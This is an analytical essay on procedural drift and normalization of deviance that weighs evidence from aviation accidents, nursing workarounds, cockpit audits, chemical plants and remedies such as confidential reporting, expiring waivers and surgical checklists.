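Drift does not explain the danger of the route itself. The FAA published the first helicopter chart in 1986 and later altered some altitudes, but it never significantly changed the routes' courses. A helicopter crew that kept to 200 feet could still pass dangerously close to an airliner. As at Bedford, people relied on a safeguard that had been inadequate from the start, and their shortcuts removed what might have compensated for it. In March 2025, the FAA took that part of Route 4 off the chart.

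### Oversight handed to the manufacturer

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit the pattern of drift less well than the other cases here. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software took its reading from one sensor at a time, so a single failure could set it off. Indonesian investigators also criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it, although Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual.

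These faults existed before any airline flew the aircraft. The danger of an accident would have been the same even if pilots and mechanics had followed every procedure from the first day.

Drift may still help to explain why the regulator did not catch the problem with the design. US law has long allowed the FAA to delegate some of its checking to a manufacturer's employees, because the agency lacks the staff to do it all. Over the years it delegated more, and on the MAX it handed further work to Boeing as the project went on. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail than it had first described. An international panel that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, and that the agency's staff did not understand the system well enough to judge it. This resembles structural secrecy, because the way the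 work was delegated scattered the information.

However, legislators and officials chose to extend delegation and defended it openly. There was also evidence of concealment, which Vaughan's term excludes. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Describing the whole affair as drift would leave out the design fault and the question of who misled whom.

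### Nurses' workarounds

These investigations all began with a disaster and worked backwards, whereas researchers who study nurses have mostly watched or interviewed people doing ordinary work. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies of what nurses do when something blocks their work. It defined a workaround as behaviour that may differ from the prescribed procedure and that overcomes an obstacle, or seems to, so that the nurse can reach a goal more easily.

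Many of the examples involve barcode systems that hospitals installed to make sure each patient gets the right medicine. A nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband at the bedside. In some studies, nurses scanned a spare barcode on a sticker, or typed in the number because that was quicker than wheeling the medication cart into the room. Others scanned the wristbands and medicines of several patients before giving out any of the doses. The computer accepted each of these methods, but they weakened its check that the right patient was getting the right medicine.

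Nurses usually had practical reasons for ignoring rules. A wristband would not scan, equipment was missing, a doctor had not entered an order, or the ward had too few staff. One of the most common motives was to give patients their treatment on time. Nurses were also more likely to ignore a rule they thought unnecessary. For instance, they skipped identity checks more often on long-term wards, where they knew their patients.

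Debono and colleagues also found evidence of how workarounds become normal practice in a group. Senior nurses passed them on to junior ones, and some worked only if colleagues cooperated. In a British study, midwives secretly gave breastfed babies bottles of artificial milk at night, against hospital policy, and called them "special" cup feeds because the policy allowed feeding from a cup. When nurses had a problem, they often turned to someone they were close to instead of the person best able to fix it, partly to protect their reputation for competence. A nurse could therefore get medicine to a patient without telling the people who could repair a scanner that it was broken.

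It is much less clear how much harm workarounds do. More of the studies described them as harmful than as helpful, but most only proposed possible effects. One of the few that measured effects found that nurses who did not check a patient's identity were significantly more likely to make an error with intravenous medication. Others looked at staff injuries and the cost of nurses' time. None measured a benefit to patient safety, though several suggested one. A nurse who gives an urgent drug before the paperwork arrives may well be protecting the patient, but a study that counts only broken rules will not show that benefit.

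The review also has limits. Fewer than 30 per cent of the studies defined a workaround, and half took place in the United States. Debono and colleagues did not grade the studies by quality, which is usual for a review meant to map a field. They completed their search in 2012, when many hospitals were still introducing electronic systems, so some of the technical obstacles may no longer exist.

### A review of 33 studies

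The accidents and the nursing studies share features such as time pressure and long periods without harm. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) looked for such features across hazardous industries in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. In February 2021 they searched four academic databases for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk, and found 147 results after removing duplicates. They kept 33 papers: 14 on healthcare, nine on energy and processing industries such as oil, chemicals and nuclear power, three on railways, two on aviation, one each on firefighting and food processing, and three with no single industry. They left out papers only about the space shuttle to avoid repetition.

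One of the researchers read each paper, extracted the passages about normalization and labelled them by theme. The team then grouped the labels into seven factors:

- people getting used to a risk
- production pressure
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- the way an organisation responds to early warnings

One explanation of procedural drift is a loop. Pressure and poor design encourage a departure from procedure, nothing bad happens, and the organisation does not react. People then come to see the risk as normal, which makes the next departure easier. This explanation is close to Rasmussen's account of migration but focuses more on how people's sense of danger changes.

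Some of the papers describe that loop in more detail. Train drivers in one study had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could run faster. On some journeys they were never clear of cautionary signals, so the signals stopped meaning much to them. Anaesthetists sometimes disconnected a patient's monitors early to get the operating room ready for the next case. According to several papers, a new safety device can also encourage shortcuts, because people feel protected and stop bothering with the older precautions. If so, an extra layer of defence may add less safety than its designers calculate.

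The factors were not equally common across industries. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and processing. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that a habit of blaming individuals may make clinicians less willing to talk about risky behaviour. The difference could equally reflect what researchers chose to write about, and it does not show that clinicians are less prone to getting used to risk.

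The evidence behind the model is weak, as the reviewers acknowledge. Most of the papers are conceptual articles, case studies or analyses of existing accident reports, and few contain new data. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a tool to assess the papers' quality, because such tools suit experiments and surveys better than essays. They relied on a single coder. Nobody had tested the resulting model. They also dropped 20 papers because they could not obtain the full text, a large number compared with the 33 they kept.

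A more basic problem is that the review's search found authors who were already using the idea of normalization, many of them to explain a past accident. They would naturally mention production pressure and a lack of bad consequences, since both are part of the theory they borrowed from Vaughan. Their agreement shows that people in many industries find the idea useful for describing what went wrong. To find out whether these factors make accidents more likely, researchers would also need to look for them in refineries, hospitals and airlines where nothing went wrong.

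## Do departures from procedure cause accidents, or are they part of all work?

Accident investigators know how events ended when they search the preceding hours and years for departures from the written procedure. People seldom follow procedures exactly, so investigators nearly always find something. *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) cites an analysis of US Chemical Safety Board reports that linked procedural problems to about 44 per cent of serious chemical-processing incidents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same problems occur when there is no incident.

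Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, argued that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If he is right, finding a departure before an accident is not evidence that departures cause accidents. Social scientists call the mistake of drawing that conclusion from accidents alone "selecting on the dependent variable", or choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

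Suppose investigators find that 90 out of 100 crews that had an accident had skipped a step. Someone then checks 10,000 crews that landed safely and finds that 88 per cent had skipped one too.

| | Had an accident | Landed safely | Share with an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped a step | 90 | 8,800 | 1.0% |
| Did every step | 10 | 1,200 | 0.8% |

In these invented figures, crews that skipped a step were only about 1.2 times as likely to have an accident as crews that didn't. Even if skipping caused the whole difference, perfect compliance would have prevented only about 17 of the 100 accidents. If 30 per cent of the safe crews had skipped a step instead of 88 per cent, the ratio would have been about 20, and perfect compliance might have prevented 86 accidents. An investigator who looked only at the accidents couldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both, 90 per cent of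 the crews that had accidents had skipped a step.

But the table treats all steps and all flights alike. Skipping a flight-control check does no harm when the controls are free, but it can be fatal when they are locked. At Bedford, investigators could connect the missed check to the crash without statistics, because the check would have revealed the lock. Dekker's objection is stronger against the general claims that crews who break rules are dangerous, or that an organisation whose practice has drifted is heading for an accident. Testing those claims requires data on ordinary work.

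### Deliberate departures on ordinary flights

A Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, puts a trained observer in the spare cockpit seat on a routine flight. Crews take part voluntarily, and the airline cannot punish them for anything the observer writes down. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain that crews make errors and meet threats such as bad weather every day, so what matters is how they handle them.

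*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers saw at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49 per cent of more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Pilots left out altitude callouts, ran checklists from memory, or continued an approach when the rules required them to break it off. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) reports a rate of 40 per cent on 700 flights by the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command between 2019 and 2023. If an airliner crashed for reasons unrelated to its pilots, investigators would still have about an even chance of finding that the pilots had deliberately broken a procedure on that flight.

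Deliberate departures did predict other errors, however:

| Deliberate departures on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

All three groups faced about the same number of threats on average, so harder flights do not obviously explain the pattern. Given these figures, Dekker's suggestion that safe and unsafe work contain equal numbers of departures looks too strong.

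A correlation between violations and errors doesn't show that breaking one rule leads to other errors. Some crews may be less careful in general, and so both skip checklists and make more slips. *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations* supports this possibility. In that study, crews that thought well of their airline's safety culture committed fewer violations and caught more of their errors.

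The way observers identify intent may also contribute. Observers cannot know what a pilot was thinking, so if a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, the observers record the misses together as one deliberate departure. They could therefore place a forgetful crew in the non-compliant group and count its other errors there.

Errors also rarely lead to accidents. Cord and Powell found that only 10 per cent of flights included a deliberate departure that the crew then mismanaged, for instance by leaving it uncorrected, and that this rarely put the aircraft in an unsafe condition. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, compared three airlines. Crews at one made 2.5 errors per flight, of which 7 per cent had consequences, and crews at another made 0.86, of which 18 per cent did. Both airlines therefore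 had about one consequential error every six flights, although crews at the first made nearly three times as many errors.

Industry-wide averages hide large differences. At one airline, deliberate departures made up 17 per cent of errors in one fleet and 53 per cent in another, and Helmreich and colleagues warned against treating their figures as industry norms. Pilots may also follow procedures more closely when observed, in which case the true rates are higher. The FAA maintains that crews soon return to normal when the observers are their peers, and some crews openly discussed breaking procedures in front of observers.

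### Was the Bedford crew unusual?

Flight recorders capture what crews do without an observer present and without anyone having to guess at intent. After the Bedford accident, NBAA collected data from 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial flight-control check before 15.62 per cent of take-offs and no valid check before 2.03 per cent. At these rates, a crew would have skipped or only partly completed the check before about 31 of 175 take-offs, but the Bedford pilots did so before more than 170.

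The base rate strengthens the investigators' finding in this case. Incomplete checks were common, but it was uncommon to skip the complete check almost every time, at least among the aircraft in the data. This comparison makes it harder to dismiss the pilots' habit as ordinary work that only looked bad in hindsight.

NBAA published monthly averages across all the aircraft, which do not show whether most crews occasionally cut the check short or a minority nearly always did. If that minority was large, the Bedford pilots were less unusual than they appear. Only about 1 per cent of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those that did were probably more careful than the rest. A check counted as partial even if the pilots failed to move just one control surface through its full range, and such a check might still have revealed a lock on all of them. NBAA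 did not compare the accident rates of crews that did and did not complete the check.

### A dozen departures per job

Ashraf and colleagues fixed cameras to the hard hats of 14 experienced operators filling rail cars and trucks with chemicals at a petrochemical company in the southern United States. They compared 1,422 of the operators' actions with the written steps. The operators departed from the procedure on 32.9 per cent of steps. They did about 15 per cent of the steps out of order and about 10 per cent by a different method. The other departures, about 8 per cent, were mostly skipped steps, with some extra ones.

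The operators made an average of nearly 12 departures in each of the 40 filmed procedures. After a spill at this plant, an investigator would find about a dozen departures to cite as possible causes.

The operators completed all forty tasks successfully, and the researchers took this as a sign that the operators' adaptations were beneficial. But forty successes are weak evidence of safety, because by the formula for clean records they rule out only accident rates above about 7 per cent per job. The researchers also sorted the departures into routine habits, efficient ways of working and extra safety measures, and defined the efficient ones as maintaining safety. They based this classification on the judgement of experts and workers and did not measure the risk. The study covered one company and one type of task, and the operators knew they were being filmed.

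A simple count of departures also gives trivial and serious ones the same weight. *Performance Analysis Technique*, by Ashraf, Jei and colleagues, describes a worker in an oil-platform simulator draining a column to check that a vessel's level readings were accurate. The worker closed two valves in the wrong order, opened a vent quickly when the procedure said to open it slowly, and did not pour the drained fluid into the proper tank, but nothing went wrong. The order of the valves may never matter, but opening a vent too fast could hurt someone if there were pressure behind it.

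Managers tend to underestimate how often people depart from procedures. Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The realities of procedure deviance*, interviewed 26 people who used procedures at a chemical plant and 13 administrators from several of the company's sites. On average, the users estimated that they departed from procedures 30.8 per cent of the time, while the administrators estimated 19.8 per cent. Three administrators who relied on internal error reports estimated 5 per cent on average. Answers in both groups ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, so the averages are rough guesses.

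The two groups also gave different reasons for departures. Five administrators thought departures were unintentional, but none of the users said so. Nearly half of the users said they departed more often on tasks they did frequently, because they knew them well. Five users said they kept closer to the procedure when a task was dangerous. If that is generally true, a high overall rate of departures may overstate the danger, because people depart less on dangerous tasks. But familiar tasks can also be dangerous, and people who do them often can stop noticing the danger.

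Mendoza and colleagues also cite an international survey in which departures were positively correlated with incidents and near misses. Like the cockpit data, this suggests that departures are more common in unsafe work, but it doesn't show whether they cause the harm. Plants with bad procedures and broken equipment could have more departures and more incidents without one causing the other.

### Two views of rules

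Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two opposing views. In the first, experts work out the safe way to do a job and impose it on workers, and violations are bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the second, rules grow out of local experience, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to different situations.

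Dekker argues that departures from procedure are part of all work. He describes procedures as resources that skilled people draw on, since no procedure can cover every situation. A computer could carry out most items on a pilot's before-landing checklist, but airlines leave the checklist to pilots because approaches differ in timing and workload.

Like Rasmussen, he cites work-to-rule strikes to show that normal output depends on departures from procedure. In aircraft maintenance, supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that he followed the procedure, while the mechanic means that he got the job done despite missing tools, missing parts or a half-hour turnaround. A strike cannot show that the usual departures are safe, because output would fall whether the rules were excessive or the schedule left too little time for necessary precautions.

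Dekker also points to naval aircraft carriers, which have a remarkable safety record even though crews have had to work out how to handle new aircraft at sea with little written guidance. He adds that such organisations closely study the gap between procedure and practice. Their record therefore offers little reassurance about a plant where managers estimate that gap from error reports.

In *Risk-management and rule-compliance*, the sociologist Hopkins argues for compliance. Under risk management, people have to weigh dangers against costs, but they get very little guidance when they must decide on the spot. He argues that organisations should do the weighing in advance and turn the result into rules wherever they can. An operator filling a tank, for example, can follow a maximum level much more easily than an instruction to keep the risk acceptably low. Hopkins would also apply rules to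 design and investment decisions, which would restrict managers as well as workers.

Both sides could cite one of his examples, the Texas City explosion. Complying with the level limit would probably have prevented the explosion, but just telling the operators to comply would not have fixed the furnace problem that led them to exceed the limit.

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, accuse Hopkins of hindsight. Hopkins wrote that managers visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig hours before its 2010 blowout had missed chances to avoid disaster, such as checking whether the flow out of the well matched the flow in. That check could still have been a good idea, even though hindsight can make a warning look more obvious than it was. Someone could judge whether visiting managers should ask about flow by considering how much time and effort the question would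 take and what it might reveal on any rig.

Supporters of compliance can overstate their case too. The president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation charity, said in its *Foundation Annual Safety Report Warns of Rising Risks* (2025) that compliance does not guarantee safety but that "without it, safety cannot be achieved". If he meant complete compliance, the cockpit observations contradict him, because about half of the observed flights lacked it and accidents are very rare. His claim is more defensible if he meant that some procedures are indispensable, but then someone has to identify those procedures.

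### Adaptations that worked and adaptations that failed

In January 2009, an Airbus lost almost all thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese over New York. The checklist for a double engine failure was written for pilots with far more height and time, and the crew got through only about a third of it before landing on the Hudson River. But the captain had immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without waiting for the checklist to call for it. This kept the aircraft's electrical systems and flight-control protections working, and all 155 people aboard survived.

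The uranium workers at Tokaimura were also adapting a procedure to get a job done, but unlike the Airbus captain, they had not been taught enough to judge the risk. The argument that front-line workers may not fully understand the hazards and controls was true at Tokaimura, although Dekker and Pitzer criticise it as condescending.

Understanding one's own task may not be enough to depart from a procedure safely. In a case Werfelman describes, air traffic control told a Boeing 777 crew to keep to 160 knots on approach. The captain told his first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet. A stable approach is safer for the aircraft making it, but controllers use speed to keep aircraft apart, and the captain never told this one that the 777 was flying more slowly than instructed. As in Snook's account of the helicopters over Iraq, the adaptation made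 sense locally but relied on everyone else's plans still working.

Dekker accepts that adaptations can fail. He describes a double bind in which people can be blamed either for following a procedure that no longer fits the situation or for departing from it without knowing enough. Pressure to comply makes uninformed departures rarer, but it also makes people follow ill-fitting procedures more often.

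His main example of the first mistake is the Swissair flight that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After the pilots smelled smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. The example is weaker than it looks, because Canadian investigators later concluded that the fire would have made a safe landing at Halifax impossible even if the crew had headed there at the first sign of smoke.

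In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018) found both good and bad adaptations in British pharmacies. They interviewed 24 pharmacy staff, who described 31 deliberate violations. Pharmacists lent regular medicines to patients whose repeat prescriptions were late, so they would not miss a dose. In another case, a patient urgently needed end-of-life care, and the only controlled drugs to hand had expired. Staff supplied them despite the risk of disciplinary action against the pharmacist, as following the rule would have left the patient without treatment.

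Other violations mainly saved time. A dispenser facing a noisy queue did not accurately measure the water for an antibiotic. A pharmacist under similar pressure skipped part of a check and gave a patient 500 mg tablets of the diabetes drug metformin instead of 850 mg. The pharmacist then closed the shop, and the company sent a second pharmacist only after that. An area manager also told the first pharmacist not to report a mistaken supply of a controlled drug, because of the paperwork.

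The researchers classed 14 of the 31 violations as routine and only five as responses to rare or urgent situations. The strongest arguments for adaptation come from those five. The study cannot show how often either kind occurs or how much harm results, because it relied on what participants chose to recall. The researchers had also warned participants that they would tell a line manager about any patient harm the pharmacy did not already know about, and nobody disclosed any.

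### Could anyone test for drift before an accident?

Dekker's theory of drift into failure is open to the objection he raised against accident reports. Its main examples are accidents, and if practice moves away from procedure in every organisation, investigators will find drift before every accident. The theory would be more convincing if its supporters could predict which organisations were in danger.

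A fair test could follow several plants after they introduce the same new procedure. Researchers would identify the steps that protect against an accident and record every month how often crews did them. If Rasmussen's account is right, crews should drop more of these steps over time, especially slow ones that rarely find a fault, and drop them faster where production pressure is stronger. His account would be weaker if departures came and went with no trend, or if crews added precautions as often as they dropped them. The checks that petrochemical operators added on their own are a small piece of evidence that not every change saves effort.

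Even if practice did move as predicted, researchers would still have to show that the drift made accidents more likely. Suppose they spent ten years following 500 plants that had drifted and 500 that had not. If the normal risk was one accident per 1,000 plants a year and drift doubled it, they would expect ten accidents in the first group and five in the second. But even if drift had no effect, chance alone would put ten or more of the 15 accidents in the first group about 15 per cent of the time. A study of this size could therefore easily miss a doubling of the risk.

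Counts of reported incidents are a poor substitute for counts of serious accidents. Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which fatalities were higher when reported incidents were lower, with a correlation of −0.82. They also cite research finding that passengers run a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents. This may be because dangerous organisations discourage reporting. A better measure would be something that equipment records automatically, such as how often a relief valve opens.

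The business-jet data offer a limited test of whether departures increase over time. Crews did not complete a full flight-control check on about 17.7 per cent of flights in January 2013 and 17.6 per cent in the last three months of 2015. Between those periods, the monthly rate ranged from about 13 to 22 per cent but did not steadily rise.

A supporter of the theory could reply that the drift happened before 2013, since Dekker wrote that practice eventually settles at some distance from the rules. The Bedford accident also happened in the middle of the period, and publicity about it may have held the rate down for a while. Both explanations are plausible. But if the theory allows departures to rise, level off or fall, no record can contradict it unless its supporters say in advance how long departures should rise and by how much.

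## What slows or reverses drift, and how well does it work?

An organisation can try to keep a particular safeguard in use without first establishing whether drift causes most accidents. The Bedford pilots needed to check their controls regardless of how often other crews did. Most remedies researchers and investigators recommend have a plausible mechanism, but few have been tested fairly, and people can become lax about a remedy just as they did about the original procedure.

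### Showing people where the limit is

After a scare, managers often widen the margin between normal work and an accident. Rasmussen expected people to adapt and use up much of the extra margin, citing radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. Safety then depends on how easily people can recover when they start to lose control. A redesign that makes the loss of control more sudden can leave them less safe than before.

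He preferred to identify where safe operation ends, make that boundary visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it. He thought this might also make work more efficient, because working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. At Texas City, a gauge covering the whole tower would have been a simple way to make the boundary visible.

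Many boundaries are harder to display because, as Rasmussen recognised, one person's boundary depends on what other people are doing. The Army pilots near Washington trusted and kept to the altitudes on their helicopter chart, but those altitudes didn't mark the boundary. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that the chart called the altitudes "maximum" in some places and "recommended" in others, and included no warning that they provided no separation from airliners.

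People can also exceed a written limit without realising it. The offshore operator that vented gas near its engine-room air intakes had described its limits in its safety case, the document that explains how a facility controls its hazards. NOPSEMA found that the supervisors did not appear to recognise that they had exceeded those limits. Alarms are harder to overlook, but people learn to ignore or disconnect those that sound too often, as has happened in nuclear plants. Rasmussen called visible boundaries the most promising approach, but he argued from theory and did not report a trial.

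### Watching ordinary work

Cockpit observers and flight recorders can reveal a missed check years before it matters. Recorders also do not depend on someone deciding that an event is worth reporting. Near Washington, one collection of pilots' reports contained about 18 close calls a year between helicopters and aeroplanes. Radar data showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of aeroplanes about 67 times a year. Other reporting systems contained more reports, so the actual gap may be smaller.

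Homendy said there was no standard measure of when aircraft were "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or track trends. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters and publish a database of them. After the accident, the FAA used several kinds of data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes around the country, but its analysis did not include the Washington airport.

*Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of a remedy that starts from recorded data. It describes Boeing's programmes against normalization of deviance. All but one of its authors worked for Boeing, so the company was largely assessing itself, and the paper reports only some of the company's projects.

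One project dealt with unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land outside set limits. Crews are supposed to break off such a landing and go around, but studies that Xu and colleagues cite found that they did so only 3 to 4 per cent of the time. From March 2022, a Boeing team worked with a Chinese airline, surveying about 320 pilots and interviewing 18. The airline then made most of the agreed changes, and its flight recorder data showed a significant rise in the share of unstable approaches that ended in a go-around. These data are better evidence than pilots' opinions, but the paper doesn't report the size of the rise or compare these crews with similar crews who had no programme.

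Boeing's evidence from its own workplaces is weaker. In 2018, five teams received training, answered a survey and used a checklist for about six weeks. They then reported fewer deviations, and the project's staff counted fewer incidents involving deviations. But people who have just learned that their employer disapproves of deviations may also become less willing to admit to them.

The paper also hints that such remedies fade with time. Xu and colleagues predicted that after several runway overruns an airline would take action and its landings would become safer, then riskier again as time passed without another overrun. The share of landings outside the touchdown zone followed this pattern. They had no data on how dangerous the pilots thought these landings were, so they could not test whether fading fear explained it. None of the projects in the paper dealt with how Boeing designs or certifies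 aircraft, which is where the faults of the 737 MAX arose.

### Reporting near misses in confidence

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but the industry had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the FAA then agreed to fund a national Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and asked NASA to run it because NASA had no part in enforcing aviation rules.

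Anyone in aviation can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. They return the strip with the reporter's name on it as proof of submission, remove anything else that could identify the person, and eventually destroy the original. If the report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

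By April 2026, the system had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts. These figures show that people trust it enough to use it. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) suits honest mistakes better than drift. The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report within ten days, but only if the violation was inadvertent. A pilot who admits to routinely skipping a check keeps confidentiality but does not qualify for the waiver. Pilots who regard skipping the check as normal have no reason to report it. ASRS also has no authority to correct a hazard, so an alert achieves nothing if the organisation that receives it does not act.

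Airlines have learned selectively from the near misses they hear about. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after near misses of types already known to cause accidents, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. Other types got less attention, such as the steep, fast "slam dunk" landing, which pilots had used without trouble until 2000, when a Southwest Airlines jet crashed through a fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California.

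### Getting people to notice a lucky escape

Earlier experiments had found that people at NASA gave a manager credit for good luck. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tried to counter this with subtle messages. In three studies, business students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically when messages encouraged them to feel accountable, to see the project as important or to be cautious about risk.

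Records from real missions show a similar pattern. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, by Dillon, Madsen and their colleagues, examined anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned flights from 1989 to 2010. It found that people reported near misses more often when safety was emphasized and when more was at stake in the project. Each factor made a difference on its own, and the two also interacted. According to BYU News, Columbia launched in a period when people at NASA were reporting few near misses.

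The experiments strengthen the evidence that emphasis on safety caused the extra reports. The mission records alone could not establish this, because leaders who talk more about safety may also hire more inspectors or change the reporting rules. It is less clear whether the effect lasts. A message may change judgements people make soon afterwards, but staff who see the same poster every day for five years may stop reading it.

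### Safety staff outside the chain of production

If a project pays its own safety staff, they have a reason not to delay it. NASA projects kept paying their own safety staff even after the Rogers Commission recommended otherwise. NASA (2013) has since expressed accountability as responsibility × authority × capability. Taken literally, the formula implies that giving more responsibility to a safety officer with almost no authority adds very little accountability.

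The gas-venting case supports using outsiders, because an inspector from the regulator noticed an entry in a drilling report that the companies had treated as routine. At Washington, the part of the FAA that ran the control towers also reviewed the automatic warnings about close encounters, without involving the aircraft's operators. Two cases are too few to show how much independence helps, and independent staff still depend on the project for much of their information. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center tries to reduce this problem by looking for patterns in mishaps and close calls across programmes, which nobody had done for the O-rings.

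Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024) argue in *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* that hospitals should treat complaints from patients and their families, outsiders who see the work every day, as warnings of drift. Staff at Morecambe Bay, in north-west England, had often told families that theirs was an isolated case, but an inquiry later found serious failings in maternity care there. Martha's Rule, a newer British scheme, lets worried families ask for a rapid review by critical-care staff. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at 13 after her family's repeated warnings. Wiig and colleagues cite early evidence that online feedback from patients is associated with death and infection rates, but their opinion paper does not test whether acting on complaints reverses drift.

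Independent safety staff are expensive, and their benefit is hard to see in years without accidents. NASA (2013) compares the agency's history to a pendulum, in which failures lead to more checks, and success and cost pressure then lead managers to cut them. A safety office cannot by itself change the expectations and limits that outsiders impose on NASA, but Vaughan argues, according to NASA (2006), that preventing accidents also requires changing these.

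### Waivers that expire

Most exceptions last until someone objects. An expiry date reverses this, because the exception ends unless someone makes the case for it again. The new case should start from the original requirement, as the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines illustrate:

| Year of change | Interval in flight hours | Increase over previous interval | Increase over 1985 interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
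| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% | 71% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% | 129% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% | 264% |

A reviewer who saw only the third column in 1994 would have been asked to accept an increase of a third. With the last column, the reviewer would have had reason to ask why the airline needed less than half as much greasing as in 1985. In a Newswise article, Madsen similarly suggests that airlines look for events the industry once considered unacceptable and now accepts because they happen so often.

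Making waivers expire does not by itself prevent routine renewal. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings had to be waived separately for each flight, and the same manager waived it six times in a row. A renewal is more likely to be carefully considered if it requires new evidence and the signature of someone who does not need the launch to go ahead.

People may also skip the review, as the FAA apparently did with its yearly check of the Washington helicopter chart. The NTSB included the failure to review routes regularly in the probable cause of the collision. The chart stayed in force whether or not anyone reviewed it. If it had been set to expire unless someone signed a review, pilots would have noticed a missed review within a year. The argument for expiry dates is based on failures, however, and a plant that put them on hundreds of minor exceptions could end up with reviewers who sign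 them all without reading them.

### Rules that people cannot follow

Some procedures make it impossible to comply with other rules. The US Department of Transportation requires controllers who may have contributed to an accident to be tested for alcohol within two hours. But the FAA used a management conference to decide whether to test, and even after a fatal crash, that conference could start three hours after the first notification. The FAA did not test the controllers for alcohol after the Washington collision. The NTSB recommended letting an on-site supervisor decide immediately.

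Other rules forbid sensible precautions. The Army told helicopter crews not to change transponder modes in flight, saying this would take their eyes off their surroundings for too long, but the change took only two button presses. The crew in the collision had probably broken this rule to broadcast their position before entering busy airspace. The equipment did not broadcast it, although Homendy reports that this made no difference to the accident. The NTSB wants the armed services to change the rule.

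Rewriting such rules removes a reason for breaking them, and people may take the remaining rules more seriously. But a rewrite can make drift official, as it did with the steel buckets at Tokaimura. Whoever rewrites a rule needs to know which hazard the rule was meant to control and whether anything else now controls that hazard.

### When a checklist becomes a formality

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Two large studies of it reached very different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on its introduction in eight hospitals around the world. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examines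 what happened when 101 hospitals there adopted checklists.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Both falls were statistically significant in the first study, but neither was in Ontario. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, but not with a near-halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

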